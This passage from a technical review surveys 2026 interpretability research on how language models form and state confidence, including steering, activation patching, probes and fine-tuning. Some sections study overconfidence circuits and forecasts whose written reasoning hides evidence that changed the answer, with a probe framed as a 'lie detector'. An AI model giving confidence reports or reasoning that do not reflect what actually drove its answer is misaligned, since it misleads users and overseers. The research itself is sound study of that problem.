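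In a *second-order* account, X_act and X_conf are separate but correlated. The person can't observe X_act directly and has to infer it from X_conf and the choice, much as one would judge somebody else's decision. Confidence can now fall below 50% when X_conf strongly favours the option not chosen. The choice also counts as evidence, so in one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, an X_conf of zero, which favours neither option, still produced a confidence of about 70% because the choices were usually right. They also describe an intermediate case, in which X_conf is X_act plus evidence that arrives after the choice.

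The second-order model includes the others as special cases. If the two variables have equal noise and a correlation of 1, it becomes the first-order model. If they are highly correlated and X_conf is noisier, confidence looks like a noisy readout of the evidence behind the choice. A low correlation between two measures of confidence is therefore not enough to show that X_conf contains information of its own.

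In a language model, log-probability confidence is the natural counterpart of X_act, since the same probabilities select the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with images in which they controlled the strength of the evidence, such as two patches of different contrast. They measured confidence as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this difference predicted correctness even among images of equal difficulty. As the evidence became stronger, the difference grew on correct trials and shrank on errors. A noisy decision variable should behave this way, because strong evidence leads to an error only when noise has pushed the variable just past the boundary.

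Fleming and Daw showed that all their models produce this pattern, so it can't be used to distinguish first-order from second-order confidence. It still supports using log-probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence behind a choice in simple perceptual tasks. The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, so it is less certain whether it extends to other kinds of task, such as hard trivia.

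Verbal confidence has the form of a second-order judgement, because the model sees its own answer before rating it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues say that their results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish it. Researchers could test the account by adapting a design used with people. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found in two experiments that people's confidence distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones more efficiently when they chose before rating their confidence. Only one of the experiments showed the overall drop in confidence that the second-order model also predicts. With a language model, researchers could ask for confidence before and after the answer, or show the model an answer it did not choose as if it were its own, and measure how much the rating depends on the answer shown.

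In the framework, selecting an answer depends on X_act, while deciding whether to give it could depend on X_conf. Stated confidence might therefore be decoupled from the quantity that selects the answer but still tied to the one that controls abstention, which is roughly the pattern in Kumaran's results. Whether stated confidence can also be decoupled from abstention is still open, because the two steering experiments measured only abstention. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced verbal confidence to activations near the answer, so those activations are a possible place to intervene.

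## Where in the network a stated confidence is formed

A language model could produce a confidence rating for its answer in two ways. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, it computes confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by going back over the question and answer. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it computes confidence while answering, stores it in its activations, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. The difference matters for decoupling because a signal that exists before the request is also available to other outputs, such as a decision to abstain. If the model instead computes confidence anew for each rating, the rating and the decision may have little in common. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested the two hypotheses in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

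The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. Gemma first answered the questions and got 77.4% right. In a second run, the team pasted each question and answer into a new prompt and asked for a rating on the same ten-class scale as in the abstention study. Each class began with a different token, so the first token after the prompt settled the rating. The prompt was a row of positions:

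question → colon before the answer → answer → **newline** → next token → rating instructions → **final colon**

The rating instructions run to more than a hundred tokens, all of them after the newline and so unable to affect its activations.

Nothing before the newline mentions confidence, although the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, which might itself lead the model to assess it. The team argues that the newline activations would be the same if the model had just written the answer. That is true only if the preceding text is identical, and the prompt that originally produced the answers began with the confidence instructions. The experiments therefore show that a confidence signal forms when the model rereads its answer, even without a request for a rating. The signal probably also forms when the model writes an answer.

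### Interventions at each position

| Position | Steering | Restoring activations after corrupting the answer | Mean ablation | Swapping between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect | Not reported |
| Last answer token | Changes the rating | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Newline | Changes the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Rating moves toward the donor's, most at layer 26 |
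| Next token (control) | No effect | No recovery | No effect | No effect |
| Final colon | Changes the rating, most at layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 | Disruption after layer 30 | Rating moves toward the donor's, in later layers |

Both hypotheses predict that steering at the final colon will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that steering at the newline will also change it, and in earlier layers. The team built its steering vectors from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". Gemma had answered correctly in all 50. Steering toward high confidence at the newline raised the ratings, and steering toward low confidence lowered them.

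However, steering does not establish whether the model forms its confidence before it has to state it. The steering vector may also reflect how well known the subject is, and a model that computed its confidence only when stating it could use that information as evidence.

In the patching experiment, the team replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from 100 other trials. This removed the information about what the answer had been, and confidence in 200 high-confidence trials collapsed to the lowest class. The team then put back the original activations at a single position and layer, and measured

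recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

At layer 25, restoring the activations at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, this would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). The nearly full recovery at the final colon is weak evidence about where confidence is formed, because the model produces the rating directly from the last layer's activations at that token.

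Only partial recovery was to be expected at the newline, because the patch repaired one position at one layer while the corrupted answer still affected every other position. Later positions had already taken in corrupted newline activations from layers before 25, and the newline itself could take in more information from the corrupted answer after layer 25. Information may also reach the rating through the last answer token. The 24.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a normal rating comes from the newline.

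Mean ablation replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. At the newline, this only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model uses the activations there but can do without some of the information they hold. Giving a high-confidence trial the newline activations of a low-confidence trial lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating. The team matched the trials in each swap on question and answer length. Control swaps between trials of equal confidence had much less effect.

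The token after the newline is a strong control because it comes one position later and a probe can also decode confidence from it. No intervention there changed the rating. Steering at a second control, an earlier colon inside the rating instructions, also had no effect.

The interventions might have put the network in abnormal states. At the higher steering strength, the cosine similarity between steered and original activations at the newline was 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of natural pairs were at 0.998 or above. The team's report that the altered activations stayed within the natural range therefore holds only for the weaker steering. In the controls, however, the stronger steering disturbed the next token just as much without changing the rating, so the disturbance alone can't explain the effect at the newline.

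### The route from answer to rating

A transformer moves information between positions through attention, in which each position takes a weighted mix of what earlier positions hold. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues set selected attention weights to zero and counted how often the first token of the confidence rating changed.

| Attention blocked in the full prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as the control |
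| Final colon to newline | No effect beyond the control |
| All later positions to newline | 20% |
| All later positions to last answer token | 50% |
| All later positions except the newline to last answer token | 20% |
| All later positions to the whole answer | 70% |
| All later positions except the newline to the whole answer | 40% |

Disruption fell from 50 to 20 percentage points when the newline kept its access to the last answer token. Much of the information needed for the rating can therefore travel through that one position.

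Blocking the direct path from the newline to the final colon had no effect in this prompt, probably because the information can also pass through the long instructions. When the prompt contained only a short request for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking this path changed about 21% of the ratings, most at layers 30 to 36, compared with about 10% for the control. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, most at layers 22 to 28. This order of layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

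The team concludes that these results rule out just-in-time computation, but the results rule it out only for the final colon, which doesn't need to attend to the question or answer. It could still happen at the instruction tokens between the answer and the colon, which include the request for a rating. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed. Some ratings therefore depend on later positions that attend to the answer directly, and part of that computation could happen on request. The team's overall conclusion is that cached retrieval is the dominant route in these settings but not the only one.

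It is also unclear whether the newline holds a finished confidence estimate or the evidence for one, such as how well the answer fits the question. Either way, the information is present before the model is asked for its confidence, in a form that a single added vector can raise or lower.

### How much the log-probabilities explain

The log-probabilities of the answer tokens predict verbal confidence only weakly, although they should predict it well if verbal confidence only reflected how readily the model produced its answer. Six summaries of them (the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10.0% of the variance in verbal confidence. Adding the newline activations at layer 40 raised this by 38 percentage points. The exact share depends on how the probe is fitted, since a separate analysis in the same paper gives an R² of about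 0.75 for the newline activations alone.

The paper interprets the extra 38 points as a sign that the model evaluates the quality of its answer. But the mean log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than verbal confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so the extra information need not be about correctness. It could equally be the model's readiness to stand by its answer, which Kumaran found in verbal confidence after removing what log-probabilities predict.

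### Other models

The main pattern held in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and when the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was less effective there. Qwen used a narrower range of confidence classes, so the team had to contrast trials rated "Likely" with trials rated "Unlikely".

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, reasons at length before answering. Patching and swaps at the newline changed its ratings, but ablating the newline did not. Probes showed that confidence information built up through the reasoning text, and the last token of that text held about as much as the newline. The model could probably use the information in the reasoning text when the newline was ablated. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which explains why swaps raised low ratings more than they lowered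 high ones.

Language models may not all store information at newlines. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined how models prepare a rhyme for the second line of a couplet, by patching in activations from a couplet whose first line ended differently. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline between the lines changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The same patch had no effect in the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, and almost no effect in Llama 3 models up to 70B, where patching the last word of the first line worked well. The Qwen result shows that Gemma 3 27B is not the only model that caches confidence, but other models could store it at a different position.

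### Steering before and after the answer

Two steering results in Gemma 3 27B seem to point to decoupling. In the study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, steering just before the answer strongly changed abstention. In the cached-retrieval study, steering at the colon before the answer did not change verbal confidence, although steering at the newline did. Together, the results resemble an intervention that changes behaviour but not the report, which would be half of a double dissociation.

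| | Abstention study | Verbal confidence study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA, with four options | TriviaQA, with free-form answers |
| Steering vector | Large minus small margin between the best answer and abstaining | High minus low stated confidence |
| Answer when steering took place | Not yet chosen | Already in the prompt |
| Output measured | The next token | A rating more than a hundred tokens later |

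The bottom two rows are the most serious problem for this reading. The abstention study steers the position that produces the choice, so the steering acts directly on the output. The equivalent position in the other study is the final colon, where steering did change the rating. Steering at the colon before the answer could affect the rating only if later positions drew on the altered activations, and it could not change the answer already in the prompt.

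The question format also matters. A model given four options can assess them before it picks one, but a model given a free-form question may have little to assess until its answer is complete. This is consistent with the probe results, in which probes applied before the answer explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence on SimpleQA but only about 20% on TriviaQA. Also, because the abstention vector contrasted trials near abstention with trials far from it, it might not have changed a stated confidence even at the right position.

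A proper test would steer at the newline and measure both outcomes. Each prompt would contain a question, an answer and the newline, followed by either a request for a confidence rating or an option for the model to withdraw its answer. The activations at the newline would be identical in both versions, because the text up to that point is the same. Researchers could then apply the same vector at the same strength in both versions and compare the change in ratings with the change in withdrawals.

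Kumaran found that vectors derived from post-answer activations control abstention in Gemma 4 31B, which is half of the evidence needed to show decoupling. The two vectors he made by removing what verbal and log-probability confidence share would be good candidates for the full test. If one changed the rating and the other changed only abstention, on questions where both outputs could change, the rating and abstention would be decoupled.

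The newline affects at least one output besides the rating. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether each was correct. They used d′ to measure how well its yes-or-no replies separated right answers from wrong ones, with zero meaning no better than chance. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss.

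Ablating the newline alone had no effect on error detection, but d′ was 0.82 when the researchers ablated the last answer token at layer 27 and 0.31 when they ablated both positions. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal. Ablating the newline affected ratings more, perhaps only because a small shift can change a choice among ten classes more easily than a yes or no. The 74% and the 24.3% are also hard to compare, since one concerns discrimination and the other the average rating on high-confidence trials. Still, the two studies show that the rating and the judgement of correctness both draw on activations at the newline, so they are unlikely to be completely independent.

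### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Even if a model had an accurate confidence signal near the answer, its stated confidence would be misleading if later layers pushed every rating upward. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took the average raw score of tokens for high ratings (70 to 99) and subtracted the average for low ratings (0 to 30). They searched for the components that increased this difference at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating.

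In Qwen, these were mostly feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Llama relied more on two attention heads near the middle of the network, together with later feed-forward blocks. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reduced the difference by 74% to 79%. For each model, at least eight of the ten most important components on one set of factual questions recurred on another set.

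Confidence seems to have depended on whether the prompt showed the answer the model had chosen, and the circuit does not respond to whether that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues chose wrong answers for which substituting the true answer made the model *less* confident, and then tried other substitutes. In one case, Qwen had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, and they replaced "architect" with "politician" (the truth), "political leader", "priest" or "board game". Across such cases, the four kinds of substitute reduced the difference by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7. This agrees with the finding that verbal confidence reflects commitment more than correctness, but only for a selected group of errors. In other cases the true answer raised confidence, and a different set of components produced the effect.

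Steering ten of these components reduced expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Much of this improvement may come just from lower ratings. If Llama was overconfident throughout the scale, subtracting 0.57 from every rating would reduce its Brier score by 0.57², from 0.495 to about 0.17, and the best score with steering was 0.146. By the same calculation, a uniform reduction could account for about 80% of Qwen's improvement. The intervention shows that these components control the level of the stated number, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

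Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reads the work on caching and inflation together as evidence of a readout failure, in which the network contains a useful signal that its stated confidence does not reflect. He tested whether training could repair the readout in Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.554). His preregistered attempt failed because almost all its training examples had high confidence. In an exploratory second attempt that included low-confidence examples, the AUROC rose to 0.774, while training on shuffled confidence values gave 0.501. The second attempt also lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed more than the readout.

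One study has measured both abstention and stated confidence after changing the same internal features. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes. Some stories ruled out two boxes, so the model could be certain where the pencil was. Others ruled out only one, so it could not. In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly gave a definite answer in 27% of cases when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of the uncertain stories.

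Mazzaccara and colleagues used a transcoder, which is trained to stand in for a feed-forward block and splits the block's computation into many separate features. They selected 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model toward words such as "might" and away from "is". Suppressing these features removed all expressions of uncertainty, while suppressing the top 20 features for certainty left answers that expressed certainty intact. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features overrides it.

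Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features turned 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers into "I don't know", but brought only 1 of 241 wrongly certain ratings below 5. This does not yet show that abstention and stated confidence depend on different internal quantities, because the model gave the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95 in the rating cases, and the expected score drifted down as the boost increased. The same internal uncertainty may have affected both outputs, but had too small an effect on the rating to change it when "5" was already so probable.

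## Probes that are better calibrated than the model's words

Cacioli's diagnosis of a readout failure is right only if a network's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. Several studies from 2026 trained probes to look for such an estimate, and the probes were usually much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. It is harder to tell whether the models use anything like the probes' estimates.

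### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their probe results come from the base version of Qwen, which was not instruction-tuned.

One linear probe was trained to predict measured accuracy, which was the share of right answers when the model answered each question 50 times. The activations for this probe came from a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another probe was trained to predict stated confidence, which was the model's rating from 0 to 100 of how sure it was that it could solve the problem. A different prompt asked for this rating and told the model not to solve the problem. Both probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

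On new questions, R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. We should expect a good fit for stated confidence, because the rating prompt ends with "Confidence:" and the probe reads the activations from which the network is about to produce the rating. The solution prompt contains no question about accuracy, yet the activations still held a fair amount of information about how often the model would be right. Much of that information may concern the difficulty of the problem, since the model had not yet produced an answer.

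The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network encodes accuracy and stated confidence in separate linear subspaces, and that its ratings are poor because they don't draw on information it already encodes.

### What perpendicular directions show

If two probes' weight vectors are perpendicular, moving the network's internal state along one of them changes that probe's prediction but not the other's. Whether the network's ratings and choices would also change separately depends on how its later layers use that state.

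Low cosines are also common by chance. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

Two quantities can be correlated even when their probes have perpendicular weights. Suppose a network stores one signal s in two places with independent noise, as h₁ = s + a and h₂ = s + b, where s has a variance of 1 and a and b each have a variance of 0.25. If accuracy follows h₁ and the rating follows h₂, the best probes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero. But accuracy and the rating have a correlation of 1/1.25, or 0.8. If a researcher instead finds each direction by subtracting the average state for low values from the average state for high values, the directions are (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25), with a cosine of 0.98.

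Miao and Ungar used ridge regression, whose penalty on large weights favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. A different penalty or a different set of questions would change the probe's weights even if the network stayed the same.

Their own results vary in this way. When they computed the directions from differences of averages instead of probe weights, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21 under the rating prompt. Under a joint prompt, which asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with confidence. However, the joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the prompt seems a more likely cause.

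In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues found similar variation in a 3-million-parameter model they trained on arithmetic puzzles. In its residual stream, correctness directions found by optimisation overlapped hardly more with those from probes and averages than random directions would.

Miao and Ungar also ran tests that use more than a single pair of vectors. For each target, they found ten directions in the same activations that predicted it, then deleted those directions. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. This doesn't rule out a shared signal, because in the example above each probe would also still predict its target after the other's direction was deleted. A better test is to predict each target from the other's directions alone.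 This would give an R² of 0.64 in the example, but Miao and Ungar got at most 0.056.

So most of the information that predicts Qwen's ratings is not about its accuracy. We would expect this from the outputs alone if the ratings hardly follow accuracy. The probes also show that the activations contain some information about accuracy and that the ratings reflect little of it.

### Steering the stated number toward the probe

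Miao and Ungar adjusted the model's ratings to match targets set with the accuracy probe for each question, for example 40%. They had already steered the model at strengths from −2 to +2 on other questions and recorded the average rating at each strength, so they could look up the strength that gives an average rating of 40%.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The accuracy of the new ratings comes from the probe. The method would work just as well with targets from a table of how often other models solve each problem.

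It is also unclear what the steering vector represents. Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the rating prompt to get a wide range of ratings. One version told the model to assume that it was probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20. They compared the activations behind high and low ratings of the same question. This comparison holds the question constant but not the instruction, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to give low numbers.

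Miao and Ungar also used strong steering. At a strength of 0.75, they added a vector three quarters as long as a typical activation vector, which moved Llama's average rating on MATH from 45% to 18% in one direction and 86% in the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues scaled theirs to 3% of the typical length. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was also solving the problem, stronger steering lowered its accuracy. This is evidence against a clean separation of rating and problem-solving, although a push of this size might damage any network. Their method avoids this loss of accuracy by asking for the rating in a separate run.

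### Forecasts and undisclosed evidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in forecasting. Silico, an AI research platform from the interpretability company Goodfire, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the team reviewed the designs and findings.

The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to make forecasts. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of questions about news events, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. Most prompts included five news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave a short free-form answer and stated the probability that the answer was right.

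The team trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would turn out to be right. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe pools layer 21 activations over the prompt and the reasoning. They also trained probes on two Zhipu AI models that had no special training for these questions.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
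| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. But its stated probabilities separated right from wrong answers as well as the probe did, so the probe was only better calibrated. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on the same outcomes might have removed most of that advantage. In a separate mathematics test, which used a model trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The Eternis result is therefore compatible with a single quantity that the model reports on a distorted scale.

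The GLM-4.5-Air result is better evidence that information is missing from the stated number. Its probe still discriminated better than the stated number after the team excluded runs in which a probability already appeared in the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar exclusion reduced the probe's advantage to 0.055, which could be due to chance.

Sarfati and colleagues then removed one article at a time from the prompts for Eternis-Forecaster. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the average stated probability changed by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The team takes this as evidence that the article influenced the forecast and that this influence did not show in the written reasoning.

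Some of these cases are probably noise, because each average covered only three runs. If stated probabilities vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two such averages will differ by more than 0.05 over half the time by chance. The measure of change in the reasoning was also crude, since it compared words and sequences of characters. When the team inserted a fabricated article instead, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

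Across both experiments, changes in a layer 20 probe's output followed changes in the stated probability, with a rank correlation of 0.57 and the same sign in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hardly changed, the signs still agreed 79% of the time. The team calls the probe a lie detector for written reasoning, which is the text that does not reflect the change. But decoupling here concerns the stated probability, and the probe's estimate mostly moves with it.

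The reasoning may matter less than its length suggests. With a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, the team inserted an empty reasoning section to make it answer at once. Its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two newer sets. Its average stated confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the test questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

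The 67% probably understates how much of the answer is determined before reasoning, because reasoned answers also vary between samples. In the 8B model, a question's most common answer made up between 30% and 66% of its answers, depending on the sampling temperature. The probe results are consistent with this, since probes on the 8B model already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

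### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

These probes were trained on outcomes to match how often the answers are right, so their calibration comes largely from that training. Even a probe that always output 37%, roughly Eternis-Forecaster's accuracy, would have almost no calibration error, so a probe's good calibration is no evidence that the model itself contains an estimate of its reliability.

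Discrimination, the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is better evidence than calibration that the network computes a probability. But a probe can also achieve it by combining simpler features. Eternis-Forecaster was right on about 90% of questions when the articles contained the right answer and on about 30% when they did not. To answer a question that asks for a court, the network has to represent whether an article names a plausible one. A probe could weight this feature and the type of question to fit the outcomes, and so produce a good probability that the network never computes. For factual questions, word frequencies alone did at least as well as the early probes of Ghosh and colleagues in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set.

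*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a probe detects, using one trained on Qwen3-14B's activations between the reasoning and the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 across all answers to a set of questions about named entities, but only 0.65 for ranking different answers to the same question. On multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. It mostly detects which questions the model tends to get right, and it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

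Xi and colleagues' results answer one version of the objection, that the probe merely learned the peculiarities of its training questions. They trained it only on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time. On three other datasets, where the model's accuracy averaged 26%, the probe's ECE averaged 0.056. A conversion table for stated confidence, also fitted on TriviaQA, had an error of 0.274 there. The activations therefore contain a fairly general signal that the stated number lacks, at least for factual questions. On mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

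None of this establishes that the model uses the signal. By removing articles, Sarfati and colleagues showed that the probe responds to evidence, not just the topic. But the probe's output and the stated probability both depend on the prompt, so they can move together without either affecting the other. Miao and Ungar steered along the confidence direction and showed that ratings depend on something along it, but they didn't show that anything depends on the accuracy direction.

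Nwadike and colleagues intervened on correctness directions in a model solving puzzles where it must combine six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and can abandon a line of calculation and go back. Near the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering along correctness directions did not reliably help. In their main comparison of attention-head interventions, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected 5 also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

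They conclude that a direction can carry information about correctness without being useful for steering. This doesn't show that the network doesn't use the information. An estimate of correctness could help determine when the network goes back or how much confidence it states, even if changing the estimate would not produce a better answer. Steering did change how often the network went back, but not in a consistent way.

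To test whether a model uses the quantity that a probe reads, an experiment has to change that quantity and measure the outputs that should depend on it. Besides steering and removal, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) swaps parts of the activations between right and wrong answers to test how few dimensions carry the effect. The position also matters, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could decode correctness at positions where their interventions did not change the rating.

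Kumaran's steering of abstention in Gemma 4 31B comes closer to answering the objection than any of these probe studies, because its vectors did not come from outcomes. It is evidence that the model uses a confidence signal, but not that this signal matches a probe's calibrated number.

### Training the report

If the information is present, training might teach a model to state it. In his attempts to do this with Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The preregistered attempt, which used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, failed. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509 after training.

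The second attempt, which used all 2,000 questions, was more successful, but the model learned to state one of two numbers almost every time. On 1,000 new questions, it stated 5% for 494 and was right on 22% of those, and it stated 95% for 498 and was right on 77%. Its calibration error was therefore still about 0.18. A probe on a middle layer of the original model had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.774 for the trained model's stated numbers.

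Xi and colleagues used a probe's scores to train a model to state better calibrated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score, but kept the answer. In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be European City of Culture, and they changed its stated confidence from 85 to 66. Another model checked that the wording still suited the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these edited responses. On the three sets outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the same kind of responses with their original numbers left ECE at 0.522.

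Xi and colleagues also trained the model using its measured accuracy on each question as the target. This label was more accurate than the probe's score, but the model's stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227. They suggest that a model can learn to state the variation in its accuracy that its activations already encode, but can only memorise the rest. If so, training can connect the information the probe extracts to the model's words, but this doesn't show whether the model used that information before training.

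Training can also create new inconsistencies. Xi and colleagues compared their method, which trains the model on probe scores, with ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence number. Some responses also included a confidence number in the reasoning. The final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of these responses with ConfTuner and 0.1% with Xi and colleagues' method.

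*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also uses a probe as a teacher but leaves the model's words unchanged. The teacher estimates correctness after the model has answered, and a small predictor learns to reproduce that estimate from activations recorded before the answer. On factual questions, averaged over five open models, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for a probe trained directly on the earlier activations and 0.756 for the teacher. The method takes little compute and gives early warning of errors to anyone with access to the activations, but it does not help a user who sees only text.

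These studies judged the new confidence estimates mainly by how well they matched correctness. Matching the model's choices is a different goal, and training for one could work against the other. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If training makes stated confidence follow accuracy more closely without changing how the model decides, stated confidence becomes less informative about what the model will do. Researchers could check for this by measuring abstention before and after training.

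### Changing the wording of the question

A trained or steered report is useful only if it doesn't depend too much on how someone asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models to state their confidence both as a number and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". Their preregistered plan required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between the two formats, but the correlation was 0.13. The numbers had almost no relation to whether the models answered or passed. The labels predicted this somewhat better, at 0.25.

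A choice with points at stake is more than a rewording, though Ghosh and colleagues describe these as slightly different prompts. Comparing numbers with labels is a fairer test of wording, and the result is almost as poor. This is partly because the numbers cluster at 90 or above. The labels had a similar problem in the base version of the 7B model, which used essentially two of the five labels.

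A number can be stable across prompts without being trustworthy. When Xi and colleagues changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B's original stated confidence varied less than the probe's score (standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.051). The stated confidence was stable because it was close to 0.9 for almost every answer.

Recalibration can hide disagreement between a model's stated confidence and a probe's output. Over all of Ghosh and colleagues' test questions, the two correlated at 0.09 before calibration and at 0.83 after the researchers calibrated each separately for every combination of model and question set. Most of that increase reflects differences in difficulty between the sets, because calibration raises both measures on easy sets and lowers both on hard ones. Within a single set, the two can still differ in which answers they rank as more likely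 to be correct.

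## The size of numbers: what hidden states encode and what models say

The size of a number is a useful quantity for comparing what a network encodes with what it states, because researchers know the right value in every example. They can't look up how confident a model should be in a single answer, but they know that 5.7 × 10² is exactly 570. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. When only one was in scientific notation, they picked the larger number 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

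### How precisely a probe reads magnitude

Yuchi and colleagues generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from 2 to 9 digits. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of each number to predict the number's base-2 logarithm. Doubling a number adds 1 to this logarithm, so the probe's errors correspond to percentage errors in the number itself. For Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on these synthetic pairs and 19% on numbers in scientific papers.

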